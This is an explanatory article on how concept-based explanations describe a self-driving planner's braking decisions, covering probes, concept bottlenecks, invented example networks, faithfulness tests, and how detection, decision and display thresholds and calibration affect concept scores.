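# Explaining a car's braking decision through chains of concepts, and how to read the thresholds on concept scores

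## How a braking decision is explained by a chain of concepts

A self-driving car brakes when its planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path and speed, selects a path that involves slowing down. In some systems the planner is a neural network, a very large formula whose numerical settings engineers fit to recorded driving. Nobody can tell from those settings why the car made a particular stop. A concept-based explanation is meant to give the reason in ordinary words. It lists properties of the scene, such as "car accident" or "stopped traffic", gives each a score, and links the scores to the action, so that "car accident" counts towards "lane blocked" and "lane blocked" counts towards "apply brakes".

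A driver or an engineer can understand such a chain quickly, but checking whether it describes what the network computed requires experiments on the network.

### From camera image to trajectory

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how traditional self-driving software divides the work among modules. Sensors collect raw data. A perception module finds objects and drivable road, and estimates the positions and speeds of surrounding road users. A prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. A planning module generates a trajectory, the path and speed the car will follow, and a control layer converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. To learn why such a car stopped, an engineer can look at what the modules passed to one another, such as a box drawn around a stalled lorry. End-to-end systems train perception, prediction and planning together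 as one network. As Motzkus and Bernhard point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), this removes the clear interfaces that let engineers test one module at a time.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built an end-to-end planner small enough to trace from input to output, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. Its only sensor is a front camera. A vision network turns the picture into a 32-by-32 grid of patches, with 384 numbers for each patch. Another list of 384 numbers, called the query, starts out from the car's motion over the past four seconds and the route instruction (straight, left or right). Four processing blocks then mix information from the patches into the query. The numbers in the patches and the query are examples of activations, the values a network computes for each scene. The network uses the final query to produce 50 candidate trajectories.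 Each is a series of accelerations and turning rates at quarter-second steps, which a simple motion formula converts into five seconds of driving. A scoring component estimates how far each candidate would lie, on average, from the path the recorded car took, and the network outputs the candidate with the lowest estimate.

This planner selects one of several candidate trajectories, and none of its output is labelled "brake". The car brakes if its speed falls along the selected trajectory. "Apply brakes" at the end of an explanation is therefore a summary of that trajectory, and it depends on how much slowing someone chose to count as braking.

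### Concepts and where their scores come from

A concept is a property of the scene that a person can name. *The tale of the deep learning model that failed my driving exam*, from an online programming tutorial, shows why people want explanations based on concepts. Sarah, a learner, stops at a green light because an ambulance appears, and tells the examiner that she would have crossed without it. The examiner then asks why a neural network also stopped. An expert inspects the network and reports that it usually stops when the average activation of a certain block exceeds 173. Both answers may be accurate, but only Sarah's helps the examiner predict what will happen at the next junction.

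A concept score measures how strongly a model, or a tool attached to it, detects a concept. Scores often run from 0 to 1, but they are probabilities only if someone has calibrated them, which means adjusting them to match how often the concept is present.

One way to get a score is to attach a probe to a trained network, without changing the network. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from the network's activations. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes the standard method. The user collects positive examples, which contain the concept, and negative examples, which do not, then runs both through the network and records the activations *h* at a chosen layer. The user then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h* + *b* is positive for the positive examples and negative for the rest. For a new scene, *w·h* + *b* is the concept score.

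The method assumes that a flat boundary in activation space can separate the two sets, but Crabbé and van der Schaar doubt that this assumption is reliable. They imagine a network that tells tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart without error. Its activations for striped animals may still form two distant clusters, with those for unstriped animals in between, so no flat boundary isolates "stripes". A driving network could represent "car accident" in the same way, with overturned lorries in one cluster and minor collisions in another. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a probe with a curved boundary to solve this problem.

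The other way is to build the scores into the network. *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a later chapter of the same tutorial, divides a network into an encoder, which maps pixels to concept scores, and a predictor, which maps the scores to the decision to stop or cross. Its toy data set consists of artificial pictures of one intersection with labels such as "green light on selected lane" and "ambulance seen". Programmers call the layer between the two parts a concept bottleneck because the predictor receives only the scores. The designers must list the concepts and label data for them before training starts. Crabbé and van der Schaar object that this assumes the designers already know which concepts matter for the task.

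The built-in layer lies on the path from image to action, so its scores can affect the action, though the predictor may give some of them almost no weight. A probe reads the activations from outside that path. It can return a high score for "car accident" because the activations contain that information, even if nothing further along the path uses it.

Researchers can also look for features first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a set of features, only some of which are active at a time. Gagvani and colleagues, and Motzkus and Bernhard, both train sparse autoencoders on driving networks that are already trained, then name each feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active.

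### An invented chain

Concept scores don't explain a decision until they are connected. A support link connects a concept to another concept, or to an action, whose score rises when the first concept's score rises. The term "support" comes from argumentation theory, which *Interpreting Neural Networks as Gradual Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) applies to neural networks. In this approach, an argument starts with a base score, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower. An explanation chain is a sequence of support links that ends in the action being explained.

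The following example is invented, numbers included. A driving network, Network A, gives a scene the scores "car accident" 0.82, "stopped traffic" 0.64 and "clear lane" 0.10. It combines them with the logistic function S(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

lane blocked = S(−2 + 3 × accident + 1.5 × traffic) = S(1.42) = 0.81

apply brakes = S(−3 + 5 × blocked − 2 × clear) = 0.70

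The car brakes when the score for "apply brakes" exceeds 0.5, and here the score is 0.70. The positive weights (3, 1.5 and 5) mark support links, while the negative weight on "clear lane" makes that concept an attacker. A screen in the car would show the explanation as a chain from "car accident" (0.82) to "lane blocked" (0.81) to "apply brakes" (0.70).

An intervention tests the explanation by deliberately changing a concept, an input or an activation to see whether the action changes. Setting the accident score to 0 and leaving the other two scores alone lowers "lane blocked" to 0.26 and "apply brakes" to 0.13, so the car does not brake. At these values, the accident was necessary for Network A to brake.

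The decision to brake also depended on the stopped traffic. With the accident score back at 0.82 and the traffic score at 0, "lane blocked" is 0.61 and "apply brakes" is 0.47, slightly too low for the car to brake. "The car braked because of the accident" is true of Network A, but it omits the stopped traffic, without which the car would have driven on.

Zero is a natural value in an invented example, where it means there is certainly no accident. In a trained network, setting a feature to zero can produce a combination of activations that no real scene has produced. The size of a measured effect also depends on the value the feature is set to. Motzkus and Bernhard use the feature's average over the data set to measure its effect, and zero to remove it.

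### A second network with the same chain

Network B, also invented, gives the same scene the same scores for "car accident", "stopped traffic" and "lane blocked". It computes the action differently:

apply brakes = S(−3 + 0.2 × blocked + 4 × other) = 0.70

Here "other" is a feature to which nobody has given a name, and its value in this scene is 0.92. The output matches Network A's to two decimals. The interventions come out quite differently:

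| Change to the scene's scores | Lane blocked (A and B) | Apply brakes, Network A | Apply brakes, Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Car accident set to 0 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Stopped traffic set to 0 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Other set to 0 | 0.81 | no such feature | 0.06 |

The car's screen would show the same chain and the same three numbers for both networks, but only Network A used that chain to decide to brake. Network B would have braked on an empty road as long as "other" stayed high.

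Every arrow in Network B's chain is still a real support link, since 0.2 is greater than zero. This matters for methods that record the direction of an effect but not its size. One example is the TCAV score, which *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes as the share of examples in which a tiny push of the activations towards a concept raises the output. In both invented networks, any push towards "car accident" raises "apply brakes", so the TCAV score is 1 for both.

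Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the action. The chain is faithful to Network A and mostly unfaithful to Network B. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation, and it must be the same for both networks because the person sees the same explanation.

People can easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes a car that drove into a wall. Debris covered the camera, the car misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, drove at 50, left the road at a bump and crashed. People follow this account easily because it uses the kinds of cause they intuitively understand in other people's behaviour. The paper assumes that the account is true, which is reasonable in a study of listeners, but a listener can be satisfied with an explanation without having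 checked whether it is true of the car.

An experiment with people can be designed so that an explanation fails if it is merely pleasing. Yeh and colleagues describe one that used pictures of objects with printed captions, such as a cab with the word "cab" underneath. One model classified the pictures by the object and another by the caption. The experimenters knew this because they had measured how well each model did with the object alone and with the text alone. They asked fifty people which model relied on the object and which on the caption. When people saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to the output, 52% got it right, about the same as guessing. When they saw concept scores, they were almost always right.

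Drivers have no such set of correct answers to check against. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports on a test car that regularly stopped as it approached a cyclist. The planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency braking procedure stopped the car, but the safety driver assumed that the car had detected the cyclist.

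### Four questions for a real system

The invented networks come with their formulas, and a look at the weights settles the matter. For a real system somebody has to find out, and there are four things to ask:

1. Does the system detect the concept correctly?
2. Does the concept influence the action?
3. Does the chain leave out other causes?
4. Does the name fit what the score measures?

Correct detection is the easiest of these to check, by comparing the scores with human labels for the same scenes. It is also independent of the others. The car that misread the speed sign detected a limit that did not exist, but that detection did cause its speed. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the network even when it describes the road incorrectly.

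Showing that a concept influenced a decision requires intervening on it, or at least estimating what an intervention would do. Motzkus and Bernhard distinguish a feature's activation from its attribution. They take activation as a sign that something is present in the scene, and they use attribution to estimate how much the feature contributed to the chosen trajectory's score. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active. A left turn was possible, but the planner went straight, and the feature's attribution to the chosen trajectory was negative. An explanation that ranked concepts by activation would have listed the markings near the top of the reasons for driving straight.

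Gagvani and colleagues first edited camera images with an image generator, holding the car's past motion and route instruction fixed. When they turned green lights red, the planner's chosen trajectory changed from driving on to a full stop, and when they added a stop sign, the car covered less distance. These edits show that the planner responds to what is in the picture, but not which internal feature carried the response. The researchers therefore took the features that had reacted most to each edit, turned them up one at a time, and measured the change in braking. In 61% of cases, the feature's reaction to the edit and its effect on braking had the same sign, compared with about half if the signs were unrelated. The correlation between the reaction and the effect was 0.172, which means that one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. The paper presents this as alignment, and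 on average there is some, but a single feature's reaction to a stop sign is poor evidence that it makes this planner brake.

For omitted causes, Yeh and colleagues offer a measure called the completeness score. It compares how well one can recover the right answers from the concept scores alone with how well the network does, after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

completeness = (best accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

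Completeness can fall abruptly. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a network outputs 1 when an odd number of *m* fair coins show heads. A list of concepts that covers all *m* coins has completeness 1, but if it omits even one coin, the others give no information about the output and completeness drops to 0. The measure's weak point is its use of "best accuracy", which Yeh and colleagues search for with flexible models such as deep neural networks. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) objects to measures that rely on overly complex stand-ins for the network, which seems to apply here. It proposes checking that an explanation made of random concepts scores as less faithful, a test that earlier stand-ins fail.

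The car's own recent motion is an obvious candidate for the feature "other" in driving. A planner usually receives it as an input, and a car that has been slowing for two seconds will probably slow for a third, whatever lies ahead. Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier findings that past motion alone does well on open-loop tests, which score single predictions on fixed scenes. To see how much their own planner depended on the camera, they ran it on 9,000 images, pairing each with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the last block's features, motion history for 24.0%, the route instruction for 26.1%, and combinations of these inputs for the rest. The shares would change with other motion histories, and they describe internal features, not braking. Still, an explanation that lists only things visible on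 the road omits inputs that strongly affect this planner's features.

Whether a name fits its score is the hardest thing to check, especially when the name is chosen last. Gagvani and colleagues found four groups of features that tend to be active together. They labelled each group with the most common route instruction and the average speed in the 50 scenes where it was most active, out of a validation set of about 106,000. The speed part of the labels is based only on each group's 50 scenes, but the route part also did well across all scenes. Assigning every scene to its most active group recovered the route instruction 98.3% of the time, though only 86.4% for right turns.

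Motzkus and Bernhard found a subtler mismatch in a planner that scores each trajectory separately for collisions, progress, traffic-light compliance and so on. A feature that responds to a car close ahead also changed the traffic-light compliance score. They attribute this to the training data, where a car close ahead often means there is a junction with a traffic light. The compliance score therefore depends partly on the car ahead, and can change when that car moves off even if the light stays the same.

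## What a threshold on a concept score says

A concept score can take any value along a scale, while "there is an accident ahead" is either true or false. A threshold turns the score into such a statement. Three kinds of threshold matter for explaining a braking decision:

- The detection threshold is the score above which a concept counts as present. Engineers choose it, usually by comparing scores with human labels.
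- The decision threshold is the score of one concept at which the action changes while everything else stays fixed. It follows from the network's weights and the rest of the scene, so engineers have to calculate it or find it by experiment.
- The display threshold is the score a concept needs before it appears on the driver's screen. Changing it has no effect on how the car drives.

In the invented Network A, "car accident" scored 0.82 and "stopped traffic" 0.64. If the screen lists only concepts above 0.7, the driver reads that the car braked because of an accident, but not that the stopped traffic was also necessary. A display threshold of 0.6 would show both concepts.

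A network can detect concepts well and still make little use of them. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) tested this in a simulated car-racing task with three concepts, only one of which was present at a time. A network called CW-Net detected the concepts with about 90% accuracy, but the concept that was present carried only 33% of the measured effect on the action, as one would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all three concepts regardless of the scene. In a redesigned network, the concept that was present carried 90% of the effect.

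### The same number on different scales

A score of 0.5 looks like the midpoint between absent and present, but its meaning depends on how the score comes about:

| Kind of score | Range | Meaning of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation of one unit | Differs from unit to unit | None, without knowing the unit's usual values |
| Probe output, *w·h* + *b* | Any number | Already on the "present" side, since the boundary is at 0 |
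| Image-text similarity (cosine) | −1 to 1 | Far above the usual value for a matching picture |
| Sigmoid output | 0 to 1 | An even chance, if someone has calibrated the score |
| Softmax output | 0 to 1, with a total of 1 for all rival concepts | As much as all rival concepts together |

Image-text similarity usually comes from CLIP, a model that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers. Pictures and captions that belong together get similar lists, and the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (2026) examined pictures that suggest a word without depicting it. Most of them scored between 20 and 25, and the paper treats scores near 30 as typical of direct depictions. The scale is apparently 100 times the cosine, so a good match has a cosine of about 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 would reject nearly everything.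 CLIPScore, a measure for grading captions, multiplies the cosine by 2.5 (*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, 2025), so a picture and caption with a cosine of 0.25 get a CLIPScore of 0.63.

Rescaling is harmless if everyone knows about it. A worse problem arises when pictures without a concept score higher than pictures with it, because no threshold can then separate them. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that this happens often with CLIP, with failure rates of 40–50%.

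Sigmoid and softmax outputs both run from 0 to 1. The sigmoid is the logistic function S from the invented example, and it scores each concept separately, so "intersection" and "close to another vehicle" can both reach 0.9. Softmax scores add up to 1 across a group of concepts, so the score for "turning left" can fall just because "going straight" has become more likely. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds in a planner. In one version, the only speed concepts were "slow" and "stopped", scored together by softmax. Because there was no concept for "fast", a high score for "slow" meant only that the car was moving.

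A concept score between 0 and 1 can be a sum of weights rather than a probability. In *Fast Concept Mapping*, Clay, König and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated agent to explore a maze and defined each concept by ten pairs of neurons that tend to be active together. The concept score is the total weight of the pairs that are active in a new image. In one image, six of the ten pairs for "level door" were active, and their weights added up to 0.66. This exceeded the detection threshold, so the door counted as present, but the score does not mean there was a 66% chance of a door.

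### Calibration

If the scores for "car accident" are calibrated, 90% of the scenes that score 0.9 contain an accident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) defines the calibration error at a score *p* as

error(*p*) = *p* − share of cases with score *p* in which the prediction is correct

If only 80% of the scenes that score 0.9 contain an accident, the error is 0.1 and the score is overconfident.

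To check calibration, engineers group labelled scenes by score and plot the share of scenes in each group where the concept is present against the score. *VOLTA* (2026) calls this plot a reliability diagram; a calibrated model follows its diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the plot in one number by averaging the gaps between score and observed share, with larger groups counting for more. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) notes that the ECE depends heavily on how the scenes are grouped, and instead uses a measure that adds up deviations across the whole range of scores. It also measures calibration on the concept scores themselves, because a well-calibrated final output would not show that the concept scores are calibrated.

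Because the ECE is an average, it can hide serious errors when a concept is rare. Suppose that 99% of frames score 0.01 for "car accident", and 1% of those frames contain one, which matches the score. The remaining 1% of frames score 0.9, but only 40% of them contain an accident. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which looks excellent, although the scores are far too high in the frames that would make a car brake.

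*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that as networks had improved at classification, their calibration had worsened. Its remedy was temperature scaling, which *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) uses as its main benchmark. Engineers divide the network's output *z* by a constant *T*, tuned on labelled data after training. For a sigmoid score with *T* = 2, S(*z*) = 0.95 becomes S(*z*/2) = 0.81. A score of 0.5 doesn't change, because it corresponds to *z* = 0, so a detector with its threshold at 0.5 still flags the same frames. Later results are mixed. *VOLTA* cites work from 2021 in which newer designs combined high accuracy with good calibration, and work from 2019 that found recalibrated networks were less well calibrated than reported.

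Probes need the same check. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022) warns that concept models attached to a trained network may be badly calibrated. Its method uses their scores as degrees of truth in logical rules, which makes sense only if a statement with a higher score is more likely to be true.

Calibration matters most when people see the scores. Kenny and colleagues showed their safety driver the concept scores as percentages, and most people would take "82%" to mean an 82% chance that the concept is present. The paper evaluates the concepts by accuracy, precision and recall, none of which measures whether concepts scored at 82% are present 82% of the time.

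### Rare concepts

Recall is the share of frames with the concept that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are right. Precision depends on how common the concept is. Take 10,000 frames, of which 2%, or 200, contain a certain hazard. The two thresholds below are invented:

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 77% | 50% |
| False alarms among frames without the hazard | 5% | 0.5% |
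| Hazard frames found | 154 | 100 |
| Hazard frames missed | 46 | 100 |
| False alarms | 490 | 49 |
| Precision | 154/644 = 24% | 100/149 = 67% |

With the loose threshold, three out of four detections are wrong, even though the detector correctly finds no hazard in 95% of the empty frames. If half of all frames contained the hazard, the same detector would have a precision of 94%. The figures in the loose column are similar to those Kenny and colleagues report for their planner's concepts, which have an average recall of 77% and an average precision of 23%.

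Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one finds 54 more hazard frames and adds 441 false alarms, about eight for each extra hazard frame. The loose threshold is better if missing such a frame is worse than raising eight false alarms. That is probably true when the hazard is a pedestrian in the road and the detector triggers gentle slowing. It may not be true when the detector triggers hard braking, since each false alarm could cause a rear-end collision. If the detector shows warnings on a screen, a driver who sees three wrong warnings out of four may start to ignore them all.

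A probe trained on balanced data can overstate the chance that a rare concept is present. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained their probes on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept. Suppose a probe is perfectly calibrated on such a balanced set, and engineers use it on video where 2% of frames contain the concept. They have to multiply the odds by 2/98 to correct for the concept's rarity. After this correction, a score of 0.5 means a 2% chance that the concept is present, 0.9 means a 16% chance, and 0.98 means an even chance. This assumes that the video differs from the training set only in how common the concept is.

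Engineers need enough labelled examples to check such estimates, and hazards are scarce in recorded driving. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched nuScenes, a public driving data set, for frames in which a car is still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. With a strict filter, they found only a handful.

### The accident score at which Network A brakes

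The decision threshold for "car accident" in Network A follows from the formulas of the invented example. With "clear lane" at 0.10, the car brakes if −3 + 5 × blocked − 0.2 is positive, so "lane blocked" must exceed 0.64. The logistic function reaches 0.64 when its input is 0.575, which gives the condition

3 × accident + 1.5 × traffic > 2.575

With "stopped traffic" at 0.64, the car brakes once "car accident" passes 0.54. Other scenes have other thresholds:

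| Stopped traffic | Clear lane | Accident score above which Network A brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.64 | 0.70 | None: the car drives on even at 1 |

A rule such as "accident above 0.54 means brake" holds only for particular values of the other concepts. The braking threshold is also independent of the detection threshold, which is the score above which an accident counts as detected. Suppose engineers set the detection threshold at 0.5. On a road with no stopped traffic, an accident score of 0.7 counts as a detected accident, but the car drives on. In heavy traffic, a score of 0.4 counts as no accident, but the car brakes.

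Network B brakes mainly because of the unnamed feature "other". In the original scene, the car brakes at every accident score from 0 to 1, so the accident score has no decision threshold. If "other" falls from 0.92 to 0.72, a threshold appears at an accident score of 0.48, but raising the accident score from 0 to 1 moves the "apply brakes" score only from 0.48 to 0.51. The accident score can change the decision only because "other" has already brought "apply brakes" close to the level at which the car brakes. An engineer therefore needs both the threshold and the size of the effect to judge how much a concept matters.

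Finding a decision threshold in a real network requires changing one score while holding the others fixed. Recorded drives don't isolate one score, because accidents and stopped traffic tend to appear together. Kenny and colleagues report that their car slowed as one concept spiked above 0.5, which is a correlation across their tests. Engineers can also build a decision threshold by attaching an action to a detection. Cercola and colleagues did this with a gate that switches on extra braking when an obstacle probe's score is high enough.

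### How published methods set thresholds

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gave each unit of an image network its own detection threshold. A unit produces a map of activations across a picture. For each unit, they found the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every location in every picture of the data set, and marked the locations above it. They then compared the marked area with areas that people had labelled for each concept:

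intersection over union = area in both / area in at least one

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the result was above 0.04. Two areas of equal size pass this cut-off if they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked against each other. But a match at this level can leave the name in doubt. The method named one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". In the highest layer tested, human raters accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of names written by people.

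The fixed 0.5% also favours concepts that cover close to that share of the total area. Suppose road covers 30% of the area in a set of fully labelled driving pictures. A unit that responds only to road marks only 0.5%, so it cannot score above 0.5/30 = 0.017 and does not qualify as a road detector. If cyclists appear in 2% of the pictures and fill 1% of each of those, they cover 0.02% of the total area. The unit marks 25 times as much, so even a perfect cyclist detector cannot score above 0.04.

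*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), which analyses models for reading breast scans, adapts the cut-off to the network by using the average similarity between units and concepts in each layer. Some similarities will always be above the average, so this method will find "relevant" concepts even in a layer that represents none of them well. *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (2026) uses a fixed cut-off, discarding any concept whose learned scores have a similarity below 0.35 with CLIP's scores. It kept 65–92% of the concepts, depending on the data set. The concepts that pass have scores similar to CLIP's, but CLIP is often wrong about whether a concept is present.

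In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed TCAV to measure how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as "zebra" to "striped". Its reference value of 0.5 means that a small push towards the concept raises the output in only half of the class's examples. The reference value is not a detection threshold, because the score describes the class as a whole. A high score for "car accident" and braking does not mean that there is an accident in the current frame.

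Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a direction to push in. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the direction many times, typically 500, each time with a different batch of random counterexamples. They keep the concept only if a t-test, corrected for multiple comparisons, shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Concepts that reliably lower the output also pass, because their scores average below 0.5. With 500 runs, even a tiny difference can pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of about 0.51 is enough.

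### Which scores are reliable

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied which part of the score range gives reliable evidence. They worked with transformers, which divide a picture into patches or a text into word fragments. These networks update each piece using information from the others, and every piece receives its own concept score. In one photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the "person" score was fairly high around the dog, although nobody was in the picture. Pieces that belong to a concept often score no higher than background. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the pieces belonging to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of pieces from samples without it. But most pictures that contained the concept had at least one piece above that level.

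Goldberg and colleagues explain this by how transformers pass information between pieces. Some components both look for a concept and strengthen it where they find it. In a simplified model of such a component, the difference between two pieces' scores grows from layer to layer:

next difference = (1 + λγ*V*) × current difference

γ is how strongly the component responds to the concept, λ is how strongly it adds to it, and *V* is a weighted variance of the scores, which is always positive. If a few scores are already much higher than the rest, the differences among the highest scores grow fastest, and these scores move further above the others. After enough layers the scores would become similar again, but real networks usually have too few layers for that to happen.

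The detector built on this result marks a concept as present if the highest score among the pieces exceeds a threshold. Goldberg and colleagues chose each concept's threshold on labelled examples to maximise F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average over all pieces and 0.69 for prompting the model directly. Detection was usually best when only the top 5–10% of scores from pieces belonging to the concept passed the threshold, because lower thresholds also passed too many background pieces. For features from sparse autoencoders, however, the threshold hardly affected the results.

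A driving system could use the highest score too, but it would need a strict threshold. The small planner built by Gagvani and colleagues divides each image into 1,024 patches. With a threshold at the 98th percentile of background scores, an image without the concept would have about 20 patches above it on average. Maximising F1 may also be the wrong goal for a hazard. In the rarity example, F1 is 0.37 for the loose threshold and 0.57 for the strict one, so maximising F1 would select the strict threshold, which misses half the hazard frames.

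### From single frames to video

A driving network computes new scores several times a second. If the accident score wavers between 0.48 and 0.52, it keeps crossing a threshold of 0.5, and a warning on the screen flickers even though the scene has barely changed. One solution is to switch the warning on above 0.6 and off only below 0.4. Another is to wait until the score has stayed above the threshold for several frames, which delays the warning.

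Engineers need to count accidents as well as frames to know how many accidents a detector misses entirely. A per-frame recall of 50% could mean that the detector finds every accident but only in half of its frames, or that it finds half of the accidents in all of their frames and never detects the others.

Averaging over time also removes flicker, but it hides short spikes. Kenny and colleagues used three-second rolling averages in some of their plots. Suppose an accident score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 for half a second, then returns to 0.1. Its three-second average peaks at about 0.23, so the plot shows no detection at a threshold of 0.5. But the planner received the 0.9 and may have braked because of it. Plotting the highest score in each three-second window would preserve the spike, but also any false alarms. At ten frames a second, with independent errors, the strict threshold from the rarity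 example would give a false alarm in 14% of windows without the hazard, and the loose one in 79%. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real figures would be lower.

If the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 and stays there, the rolling average takes 1.5 seconds to reach 0.5. A car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in that time. If the planner responds to the jump at once, the plot will show the car braking before detecting the accident.

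## Concept bottlenecks trained on driving video

Researchers have also trained concept bottlenecks on driving video. These networks use the concept scores to compute the action, but a score can still encode much more than the concept it is named after.

### Two parts and a joint loss

*Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2020 paper by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues that shares its title with the tutorial chapter, describes the version that later driving studies adopted. With *g* for the encoder and *f* for the second part, which the tutorial calls the predictor, an input *x* gives:

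concept scores = *g*(*x*)

action = *f*(*g*(*x*))

For each training example, *y* is the correct output and *c* the list of concept labels. Engineers can train the two parts independently, so that *f* learns from the true labels and never sees the encoder's scores. They can also train the encoder first and then fit *f* to its scores. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

loss = task loss(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ × sum of concept losses(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

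The task loss penalises wrong outputs, the concept losses penalise wrong concept scores, and λ sets the weight of the concept losses. If λ is 0, nothing in the training objective makes each score match the concept it is named after.

Koh and colleagues compared the methods on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. Independently trained models misidentified the species in 24.0% of photographs, jointly trained models in 19.9%, and an ordinary network without concepts in 17.5%. Joint training did better than independent training because it could adjust the concept scores to suit the task.

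Explanations are easiest to read when *f* is linear, meaning it multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. A concept's contribution is then its score times its weight. In the invented Network A, "car accident" contributed 0.82 × 3 = 2.46 to the sum behind "lane blocked", and "stopped traffic" contributed 0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96.

A network that chooses between several actions has a set of weights for each, and only the differences between these sets affect the choice. If "traffic light ahead" has a weight of 2.0 for stopping and 1.8 for going straight, a score of 1 favours stopping by 0.2. A contribution can also look large when the score is no higher than usual. A CLIP score of 0.25 with a weight of 10 contributes 2.5, even if the concept also scores 0.25 in scenes that don't contain it. Subtracting the concept's average score before applying the weight gives a fairer measure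 of its contribution.

Intervening on a score shows how the network uses it, but Koh and colleagues stress that it does not show what would happen if the concept changed in reality. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether seeing and changing concepts helps people. In one of their two studies, 363 participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent and, unlike a driver in traffic, could take their time. They were right 76% of the time unaided, 81% when they saw the network's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could change them. The two-point gain from seeing the concepts was not statistically significant. On emails that the network got wrong, however, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

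### Steering and following distance from 643 concepts

In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) built what they believed was the first concept bottleneck for driving. They asked GPT-3.5 to list traffic scenarios as captions beginning "a photo of", first in general and then for topics such as weather, lane changes and city driving. They added human-written scene descriptions from nuScenes and removed duplicates by hand, leaving 643 concepts, such as "clear skies" and "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity".

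The score for each concept is the cosine similarity CLIP computes between the concept's caption and the video frame. The researchers used no concept labels and no concept loss, so whether a score matches its name depends entirely on CLIP. The second part is a Longformer, a transformer designed for long sequences, which predicts the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead, but not braking. Its inputs are the concept scores and the car's past speed, steering angle and distance to the vehicle ahead. The concepts are therefore not a true bottleneck, because the Longformer can also use these past measurements directly.

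The study used two data sets. Comma2k19 contains commutes in the San Francisco Bay Area, mostly on motorways, in one-minute sequences. From nuScenes, the researchers took 250 city scenes of 20 seconds each. The table gives average absolute errors, with distances presumably in metres:

| Input from each frame | Comma2k19: steering | Comma2k19: distance | nuScenes: steering | nuScenes: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
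| 643 concept scores | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| CLIP image features, no concepts | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| ResNet image features, no concepts | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| GapFormer, an earlier system without concepts | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Replacing CLIP's own image features, the closest comparison, with concepts reduced the distance error but increased the steering error on both data sets. This may be because many captions describe how close other vehicles are, while few describe the curve of the road. GapFormer had smaller distance and steering errors than the concept model on both data sets, although Echterhoff and colleagues call their results competitive.

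The errors also varied greatly with the number of concepts. With 48 concepts picked at random, the distance error on nuScenes fell from 4.21 to 0.02. If the unit is metres, an error of two centimetres seems too small for an estimate from images 224 pixels wide. The network may have carried forward the past distances among its inputs. The comparison doesn't include a version with only the sensor history, which would have tested this.

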